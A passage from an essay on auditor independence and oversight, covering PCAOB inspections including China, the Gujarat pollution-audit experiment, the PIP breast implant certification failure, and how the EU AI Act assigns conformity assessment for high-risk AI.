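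*Audit Regulation and Debt Financing*, another study of companies outside the United States, seems to reach a different conclusion about timing. It found that the threat of an inspection mattered more than the inspection itself, and that lenders attached fewer and looser conditions to loans where the PCAOB had access. Both studies could be right if lenders know which countries admit American inspectors but not which firms the inspectors have already visited.

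American companies are affected too, because their auditors often hand foreign work to other firms. Chen and Conaway (2022), in *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?*, note that about 80% of Fortune 500 audits involve auditors from more than one country, and that foreign firms may do as much as half the work. In 2017 the PCAOB sanctioned partners at PwC Brazil over their audit of a subsidiary of the food company Sara Lee. Sara Lee had been forced to correct its accounts, and its shares fell 7% on the day it announced the correction.

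Chen and Conaway found that US multinationals' shares fell by an average of 0.43%, or about $45 million per company, when news broke that a country where they had large operations was refusing to admit inspectors. When such countries later agreed to inspections, the shares rose by 0.72%, or about $75 million. Some of this may reflect news about relations with the country in general, but investors also reacted well to clean inspection reports on foreign auditors and badly when those auditors failed to fix problems with their quality controls.

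### Better work or more cautious work

Lamoreaux's results, like Francis and Wang's, could mean only that auditors became more cautious. Going-concern opinions are an especially doubtful measure. Aobdia, in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, had access to the PCAOB's findings on individual audits and found that audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to be deficient. Aobdia suggests that some auditors use the warning as a disclaimer. If the client later fails, the auditor can point to the warning even if it did little checking.

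There is direct evidence that inspections can make auditors too cautious. Banks must estimate how much they will lose on unpaid loans, and inspectors often criticise auditors for accepting these estimates too easily. Stuber and Hogan (2021) found that as inspectors criticised this part of audits more, listed banks' estimates became more conservative but less accurate. The auditors seem to have tried to satisfy the inspectors rather than get the number right. Stuber and Hogan saw no such response in audits of private companies, which the PCAOB does not inspect. Auditors can evidently become more careful, or more defensive, only in audits that are open to inspection, although Shroff found that improvements did spread to clients that the PCAOB could not examine.

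The evidence on internal controls is more encouraging. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that auditors gave more adverse opinions on clients' controls after inspectors reported more deficiencies in internal control audits. They gave more of these opinions to companies whose accounts contained errors at the time, which caution alone would not explain. Audit fees also rose, probably because auditors did more work.

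Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that inspections improve audits, but weaker evidence that they improve every part of an audit. Inspectors can tell from a file whether the auditor tested a control, but they have a much harder time telling whether an estimate of future losses is right. An auditor who expects criticism of an estimate can easily avoid it by choosing the more pessimistic figure.

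Selection is also a problem, because companies that hire an auditor with American clients may have bigger ambitions than their neighbours, and Shroff's matching may not capture this. But selection probably doesn't explain all the results, since the difference in Lamoreaux's study was absent before inspections and borrowing in Shroff's study changed only after the report.

The penalties behind the inspections were not obviously severe. Baylor Business Review's *On Closer Inspection* recounts that the Project On Government Oversight, a campaign group, called the PCAOB "toothless" in 2019. If that was fair, auditors changed their behaviour mostly because someone might read their files and publish the results. The simple model would predict this when p and R matter more than S.

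### China opens its files

China blocked PCAOB inspections of its auditors for much longer than most countries did. In 2020 the coffee chain Luckin, then listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law that December. It requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two. The ban punishes the company, although only the company's government can let the inspectors in. But about 200 companies stood to lose their American listings, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*, and Beijing had an interest in preserving those listings.

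In August 2022 the two sides reached an agreement that gave the PCAOB access to the papers and staff of any firm it chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions", its chair, Erica Williams, said in Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. Inspectors arrived in Hong Kong the next month. In December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time, and US-listed Chinese shares jumped. The jump is weak evidence of trust in Chinese audits, because the news also made delisting less likely. Williams warned that the announcement was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms, CFO Dive reported.

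The first inspection reports, in May 2023, confirmed this. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen in mainland China, and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. In the same year's inspections, the rate for the Big Four's American firms was 26%, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Eight audits are too few to establish a national rate, especially since inspectors look for risky ones. Williams also said that first inspections in other countries had found similar numbers of problems. This could mean that auditors do worse work before their first inspection, or only that they don't yet know what American inspectors expect to find in a file.

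In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million for failing to stop staff from sharing answers in internal training tests. In September 2024 Chinese authorities penalized PwC's mainland firm, PwC Zhong Tian, over its audits of the main Chinese unit of the property developer Evergrande, which had grossly inflated its revenue. They took 441 million yuan (about $62 million) in fines and confiscated income and suspended the firm for six months. Hong Kong's securities regulator settled its investigations of PwC's Evergrande work in April 2026, and Evergrande's liquidators went to court over the matter, according to Accounting Today's *Court to review Evergrande liquidators' challenge to audit watchdog* (2026).

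A country that shuts out foreign inspectors can therefore still be strict with auditors. But China imposed its penalty after Evergrande had already collapsed, and the PCAOB could not have inspected that audit anyway, because Evergrande's shares traded in Hong Kong. A heavy punishment after a famous bankruptcy shows auditors how large the penalty S can be, but it does much less to persuade them that anyone will examine an ordinary audit.

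Access also depends on politics. SEC chair Paul Atkins said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to MLex's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators. It was the first visit to China by a head of the board, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

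### The board in 2026

In 2025, while the PCAOB was trying to keep its access to China, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. It also reduced the chair's pay by 52% and other members' pay by 42% (Lynn, 2026). Because the board's legal powers are unchanged, an index of laws would record no change in American auditor oversight, while the staff and budget figures that Jackson and Roe prefer would show a decline.

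Reported audit quality has meanwhile improved. Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. A PCAOB staff report in October 2026 also described continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

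George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer who spent 12 years there, doubts that audits improved that much. On CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kramer puts the odds that chance produced the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. That calculation doesn't show whether audits got better, inspectors became more lenient, or inspectors picked different audits. Kramer's other evidence is circumstantial. The board dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025, but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with Ernst & Young's last. Firms may ask the board to change a draft and can then appeal to the SEC, so the delay might mean that somebody removed findings. The board's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at Ernst & Young, and neither body has said whether they recused themselves. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps the relevant documents secret.

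The PCAOB still enforces its rules. In November 2026 it revoked the registration of 97 audit firms, the largest mass revocation in its history, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). It also created five specialist enforcement units, according to *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026). *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, which could let inspectors examine more audits. This could also give the firms some influence over which audits are examined.

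How often companies have to correct accounts that the Big Four approved in these years will be a better test than the inspectors' own reports, though these corrections can take a long time to appear.

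## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

American inspections changed how closely auditors were watched, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, also changed who chose and paid them. Four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, ran it in 2009 and 2010 with the state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Repeat measurements at the same chimneys and drains, called backchecks, gave them a close estimate of actual pollution to compare with the auditors' reports.

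### Audits that cost less than the measurements

A High Court order has required Gujarat's most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution control board. The plant chose the auditor and negotiated the fee.

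On paper the safeguards were strict, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe them. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could keep a client for only three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Auditors could not sell consulting to the plants they audited either, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*. (J-PAL is a research network that specialises in randomised trials.)

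Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. Most of the plants were textile factories, and taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently making up at least part of their data. The board thought the audits useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Industry sued to have the requirement abolished because the board never followed up on the reports, but lost.

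Yet the board did act against polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had utilities disconnected at roughly 10% of them. Gujarat thus enforced its rules against plants but barely oversaw their auditors, and in the simple model above, this combination makes false reports most tempting.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

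Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for proper measurements and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the backchecks but not when they would happen.

In the first year, all auditors received the same fee regardless of accuracy. In the second year, the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

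In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment reduce the auditor's gain G, backchecks raise the chance of exposure p, and the bonus slightly raises the sanction S.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but only 19% were in that range when backchecked. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks.

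Readings could bunch below a limit without any false reporting. Plants might clean up just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants already met. In either case, the backcheck readings should have bunched there too.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
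| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors still reported far more plants just below the particulate limit than the backchecks showed.

Perhaps better auditors had joined the new system. But 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once, which allowed Duflo and colleagues to compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not chosen it. (On a smaller set of readings matched with backchecks, the same firms also reported more accurately under the new system, but that difference could be due to chance.)

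This is a cleaner comparison than any from audits of company accounts. The firm had the same name, certificate and regulator in both groups of the experiment, so neither its reputation nor the law can explain why it reported differently. A reputation for accuracy did have some value in Gujarat, where a companion study found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more. But most plants seem to have wanted auditors with a reputation for leniency.

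### Cleaner plants, but mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, a 28% fall according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few heavily polluting plants under the old system also accounted for much of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think these readings were genuine.

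The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose because the board seldom punished smaller violations severely. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. An honest audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, and those were the plants that cut their pollution.

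Better audits and enforcement against the plants each made the other more effective. Honest reports would probably have achieved little if the board had never punished anyone, and the board's penalties had less effect while auditors were hiding violations. The experiment did not directly measure whether officials came to trust the reports. The plants' response suggests only that their owners expected officials to use the reports.

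Duflo and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### How much was due to the backchecks?

The new system applied independent selection, central payment, backchecks and the bonus together at every plant, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. This matters for comparing enforcement with other conditions, because backchecks are a form of auditor oversight.

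Auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the first season, a year before they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Their readings drifted down over that year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. The plants probably did not become dirtier overnight, so part of the earlier decline may have come from auditors becoming lenient again once they saw that nothing happened to inaccurate colleagues. But the bonus started for everyone at the same time, so something else that changed then could have caused the jump.

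The other clue comes from the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. Even there, audit firms began to report more accurately when the colleges had recently rechecked their work in unannounced backchecks. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, raising p can improve audits without changing who pays.

Higher fees alone do not explain the results well. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more. Without backchecks, they could have kept the extra money and not improved their work. The researchers argue that the other parts of the reform also depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the backchecks, and if nobody rechecked the work, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned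 auditor.

### Doubling government inspections

The same researchers also tested extra government inspections, a more familiar kind of enforcement. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes this experiment with 960 plants, 481 of which received the extra inspections. The sample overlapped with that of the audit experiment but included plants that did not need an audit. Teams of recently retired board staff visited plants that the researchers chose at random.

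Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported preliminary results to the study's funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. The board cited the inspected plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. Pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They attributed this to the several steps that remain between an inspection and a penalty.

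Distance from a penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because an audit report is also several steps away from one. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) places more emphasis on which plants received the extra inspections. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. In the paper's simulations, inspections that the board assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the board had poor information about which plants were dirty, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

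Honest audits could supply some of that information, which may be why they reduced pollution more than extra inspections did. But the difference between the two estimates is not large relative to their uncertainty, and the samples differed. The experiment also measured pollution rather than the accuracy of audits, so it is evidence against spreading inspections evenly across plants but has little bearing on inspections of auditors, such as those the PCAOB conducts.

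### What governments did next

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) complained that nobody needed an expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest, and that the old system was a straw man. Some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. The first complaint is partly fair, though the size of the effect was not obvious in advance. As for the second, the old system had been in force for 13 years and shared its basic arrangement with most company audits.

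Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed fee. The scheme also provided for academic experts to recheck auditors' work, according to 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funded the study. J-PAL's account, updated in 2022, mentions no evaluation of the statewide scheme and no repeat of the trial elsewhere, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted beyond two years. Duflo and colleagues worried that the people rechecking audits might eventually collude with auditors.

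Gujarat was also an unusual place for this experiment. Its courts had imposed the audits, citizens were campaigning against pollution, and the board, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the old system had failed. The board had invited economists to test its auditors, so it was probably more willing than most regulators to act on the results.

Other Indian governments have copied parts of the package. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) chooses auditors at random and pays them from fees charged to the plants. But it exempts plants in its "orange" category, a step below the most polluting, from routine inspections if they submit such an audit. Gujarat's audits worked alongside government inspections, so the experiment is not evidence that audits can replace inspections.

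National rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they refer to audits that a project's owner assigns as well. They leave fees to later guidelines. The agency in charge must monitor auditors and can discipline them, but its listed duties do not include rechecking a set share of their readings. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that industries will be able to hire auditors for their own compliance. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant. The government put the National Productivity Council in charge in March 2026, but the application forms for auditors were still being prepared in late May.

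### From chimneys to software

Central payment should be fairly easy to apply to software audits because it does not depend on what the auditor measures. Setting the fee would be harder. The researchers could work out the cost of a fixed set of samples, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take to examine an unfamiliar AI system. Proposals to stop AI developers from paying their own auditors face the same difficulty. If the fee is too low, auditors will do less thorough work no matter who pays them.

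Random assignment requires a pool of roughly interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and an audit took about three days on site. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend time learning a client's affairs, as with company accounts. Longer assignments would also make sense for a complicated AI system. If only two or three firms can do the work, assigning them randomly offers much less protection, especially if they hope to sell the developer something else.

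Backchecks could work even better for some software than for factories. Pollution changes from day to day, but a second team can run the same version of a bank's loan model on the same applications and should get nearly the same results. Repeating the test would expose an auditor who had invented or altered its figures, provided the bank kept the old version and gave the second team equal access. It would not reveal a problem that neither team tested for. Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants with a legal limit for each, whereas two honest auditors of a loan model may disagree because they define fairness differently.

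Plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. A software company could likewise give its auditor a version that behaves better than the one its customers use. Paying the auditor differently would not prevent this, but unannounced tests of the live product might.

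## European product certification: from breast implants to high-risk AI

In the European Union, makers of many risky products choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned. The EU's AI Act extends this system to some AI products. The system's longest and best-documented failure involved breast implants, and the lawsuits that followed are a rare case of one certifier being judged under different liability laws.

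### A national licence to certify for all of Europe

The system dates from the 1980s, when the EU wanted to let goods move freely without writing detailed rules for each one. As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the law sets broad safety requirements and European standards bodies work out the technical details. The law presumes that a product complies if it follows these "harmonised standards". The manufacturer then puts a CE mark on the product and can sell it anywhere in the EU.

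Makers of low-risk products can do this without any outside check. Makers of riskier ones need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to certify products against EU law and has notified to the European Commission. Most notified bodies are private companies. In Germany, the certification firms known as TÜV also inspect cars under delegated state authority, so the victim of a bad car inspection has a claim against the state. But Langenbucher notes that when TÜV certifies a medical device, it is only a contractor to the manufacturer.

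Each country supervises the notified bodies on its own territory, but those bodies can take clients from other countries. A French manufacturer can hire a German certifier and sell its product in Spain. France and Spain must accept the certificate, though neither supervises the certifier that issued it. A manufacturer can therefore look for the certifier most likely to approve its product, a practice known as auditor shopping. A country also has little to gain from being strict, since its certifiers earn fees from all over Europe and most of the patients at risk live in other countries.

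Under the rules in force at the time, the certifier of the riskiest medical devices reviewed the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for designing, buying materials and manufacturing), examined the design file, and returned periodically to check whether the company still followed its procedures. It did not have to test the devices coming off the production line.

### Industrial silicone

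Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company founded in 1991, sold breast implants around the world. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. When breast implants moved into the highest risk class, PIP also had to submit its design, which it did on 25 February 2004. TÜV certified the design 19 days later. The design file specified a medical silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier.

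According to the criminal investigation, PIP began filling many of its implants with a cheap industrial gel in October 2002. It used this gel and the approved one at random, so a woman could not know which she had unless a surgeon removed the implant. TÜV carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008 but never tested an implant. It announced every visit in advance, which gave the staff time to hide the industrial gel.

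Accounts differ on how well PIP hid the fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it falsified invoices so that it seemed to be buying enough medical gel. But the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, relied on a finding that PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its database and did not alter the NuSil records. Those records showed a sharp fall in purchases from 2002 and none in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. They told criminal investigators that raw material supplies were one of the first things they looked at on such visits.

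The French health agency received warnings in 2009, inspected the factory for two days in March 2010 and found the wrong gel. The inspection worked much like a backcheck, except that the agency already knew something might be wrong. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were prone to early rupture, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed.

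In DeAngelo's terms, TÜV failed to discover the problem, and there is no sign that it knew of the fraud and kept quiet. TÜV Rheinland points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that French criminal courts treated it as one of PIP's victims, and says its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products.

TÜV also had a reasonable answer about the purchasing records, though the size of the discrepancy weakens it. It told the court that to compare gel purchases with production, its auditors would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials, work out which implants contained it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Nobody would do this without a reason for suspicion, and TÜV said that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. Old stock might explain one year of low purchases, but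 purchases had already collapsed two years earlier.

### The same visits in German and French courts

PIP went into liquidation in March 2010, so women sued others instead, including doctors, clinics, health authorities, PIP's insurer and TÜV. The claims against TÜV in Germany and France concerned the same factory visits and the same EU directive.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received her implants at a German clinic in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000 and lost in two courts. The second court held that a certifier works to help the manufacturer reach the market, not to protect patients. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's top court what the directive required of certifiers.

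The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim damages. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the court held that this did not give patients a right to compensation either.

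| Date | Court | Outcome for TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable, reversing the 2013 ruling |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable, in new cases with over 20,000 claimants |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court | Not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | France's highest civil court | 2015 ruling quashed |
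| February 2020 | Germany's highest civil court | Another patient's claim revived |
| January 2021 | Appeal court, Versailles | In TÜV's favour |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable, upholding the 2017 rulings |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable for part of the period |
| May 2023 | France's highest civil court | Breach of duty confirmed, damages reopened |

Langenbucher describes the German and French outcomes as diametrically opposed, and attributes this to the EU court's decision to leave liability to national law. This fairly describes what happened to the claimants, but the legal difference is smaller. Both countries' highest courts accepted that a certifier must act on warning signs, and they disagreed about whether there had been any. The German judges concluded from Schmitt's submissions that TÜV neither knew nor should have known about the fraud. The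 French judges had the findings of the criminal investigation and treated the missing gel purchases as an obvious warning. They reasoned that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew that auditors were coming.

German law has also changed since Schmitt lost. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020), the same court that had rejected her claim, held that the certification rules exist partly to protect patients. MedTech Europe's *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) summarises the ruling as allowing patients to sue a certifier for breaching its legal duties, but not under its contract. The court sent the case back to Nuremberg for a new hearing. Still, according to DW, a lawyer for the French claimants said when the Paris court ruled in 2021 that he knew of no successful compensation claims in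 other countries.

In France, TÜV paid €5.8 million after the first Toulon judgment, but the appeal court then cleared it, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported in 2015. In the second round, described in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who could not show that they had the certified model. It confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total. Final awards could be much higher. Thirteen women later won between €7,000 and €37,000 each, with an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that average, 13,456 claims would cost about €223 million, though 13 cases are a poor basis for a forecast.

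The French courts also disagreed about which women TÜV had failed. The Paris court limited its liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The court in Aix had held it liable from April 2001. PIP had not begun the fraud until late 2002, and the auditors should first have noticed it during a visit in November 2004. In 2023 the Cour de cassation found that the Aix court had chosen the wrong start date, reopened the question of damages and sent it to a court in Lyon.

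### A penalty 18 years later

TÜV faced a much higher litigation risk in France than in Germany under the same EU rules. The audit firms in Gujarat also worked under two systems at once, but they did separate audits under each. German and French patients relied on the same visits to the same factory, so TÜV could not have been more careful for the French patients than for the German ones.

TÜV's auditors could not have responded to the difference, because nobody knew about it at the time. They missed the gap in PIP's purchasing records in November 2004, and France's highest civil court did not confirm until May 2023 that this was a breach of duty. In between, some French courts ruled for TÜV and others against it. A manager deciding in 2004 how many days to spend at PIP would have had little reason to worry about such a distant and uncertain penalty.

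The case also can't show whether TÜV's audits improved once it started losing in court, which would be more useful to know. Any certifier whose clients sold devices in France had the same reason to take more care, wherever it was based. The EU also tightened its inspection rules in 2013, the year of the first Toulon judgment, so any later improvement could have come from the new rules. A proper test would compare certifiers whose clients sold a lot in France with those whose clients sold little there, before and after the French rulings, using independent tests of the devices to measure quality.

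The litigation reveals a weakness in the rule itself. If certifiers have to investigate only when they see warning signs, those who check less will see fewer signs. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen ask how TÜV could have learned of the fraud, other than from public sources, if it never had to make unannounced visits. The French judges concluded that the signs were in records TÜV's auditors had checked. But TÜV might have had a better defence if its auditors had never opened them. A duty to make particular checks avoids this problem, because a certifier that skips one breaks the rule whether or not it suspected anything.

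### A fictitious hip and a smaller market

PIP's fraud might have deceived even a conscientious certifier, but in 2012 the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether certifiers would approve a product whose own paperwork showed that it was dangerous. Their undercover reporters posed as a Chinese manufacturer and asked notified bodies to certify a fictitious metal hip implant. Its file resembled that of a real implant that the maker had withdrawn after many patients needed further surgery. Deborah Cohen's account in the *BMJ*, *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012), describes certifiers willing to help the product reach the market.

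An investigation like this can't show how common such certifiers were, and a certifier that expresses interest in a customer might still refuse to certify the product. But a few lenient certifiers are enough to undermine the system if manufacturers can keep looking for them. If each certifier independently has a 5% chance of passing a particular bad product, a manufacturer that tries ten has about a 40% chance of getting it passed. The average quality of certifiers then matters less than whether a manufacturer can try again after a refusal without the next certifier finding out.

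The EU responded to these scandals in two stages. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined national authorities in inspecting the notified bodies that certify medical devices. National authorities then had less incentive to be lenient with domestic certifiers, because other countries could now see how each authority did its job. Some certifiers lost their designation or gave it up.

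A regulation adopted in 2017, and applied to most devices since 2021, made joint inspections a permanent part of designation. It also specifically addressed PIP's methods. Certifiers must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. For the riskiest devices, they must check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals.

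There were around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012, and about 50 had qualified under the new regulation by 2025. The joint inspections gave the weakest bodies a reason to leave, but the smaller number does not prove that the remaining ones are better. The reduction helps only if the bodies that left were the lenient ones. In the example above, cutting the market from 80 equally lenient certifiers to 50 would make it little harder for a determined manufacturer to get certified.

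The reform also created a backlog of applications. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new regulation and certifiers had issued 1,990 certificates, according to Commission figures. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to obtain new certificates. Manufacturers complained of higher fees and said they were withdrawing some products because certifying them was no longer worth the cost.

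Long waits and high fees could result from certifiers doing more work than before or from a shortage of certifiers. They don't show whether a certifier today would catch a fraud like PIP's. To find out, someone would have to recheck the certificates, for example by buying certified devices and testing them against their design files.

### Which AI systems need a certifier

The AI Act uses the EU's product-safety system but exempts most high-risk AI from that system's outside checks. Its high-risk rules cover two groups. The first is AI in products such as medical devices and machinery that already need an outside certificate under other EU laws. The certifier for those products also checks compliance with the AI Act. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, hiring, education, law enforcement and biometrics (such as remote face recognition and emotion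 recognition).

Under Article 43, companies that develop AI for these listed uses, which the Act calls providers, can generally assess their own systems. They check their quality procedures and technical documents, declare that the system complies and add the CE mark. The exception is biometrics, where a provider needs a notified body if harmonised standards do not exist or it has not fully applied them. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

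| High-risk system | Who must assess it before sale | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, without them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside certification | The product's notified body | 2 August 2028 |

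The developer of the bank's loan model would therefore also certify it. (General-purpose models have separate rules, which do not involve notified bodies.) According to Langenbucher, EU lawmakers originally wanted more outside assessment but did not want to rush member states into setting up AI certifiers. The Commission can extend the requirement later. For now, authorities are supposed to catch bad self-assessments after the product is on the market.

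Biometrics providers need a notified body until the European standards bodies finish the harmonised standards, which they were still writing when Langenbucher published in May 2026. After that, any provider that follows the standards in full can do without one. The law will therefore require less outside checking as the standards become better developed, even though outside checks would be most reliable with clear standards.

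The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to the dates in the table. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies and certifiers time to prepare, but it also means that nobody can yet judge the Act's certificates by how the certified systems perform. It is uncertain how many notified bodies will be ready when the duties begin. AI in medical devices is more likely than the listed uses to face a queue like the one for medical devices, because it will go to certifiers that are already busy, while few of the listed systems need a certificate.

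### Old weaknesses in the new law

Where the AI Act does require a notified body, it fixes part of what went wrong at PIP. The certifier can demand access to the data used to train and test the system. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the certifier, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. An AI certifier would therefore find it harder to argue, as TÜV could, that its job was to verify procedures and not to test products.

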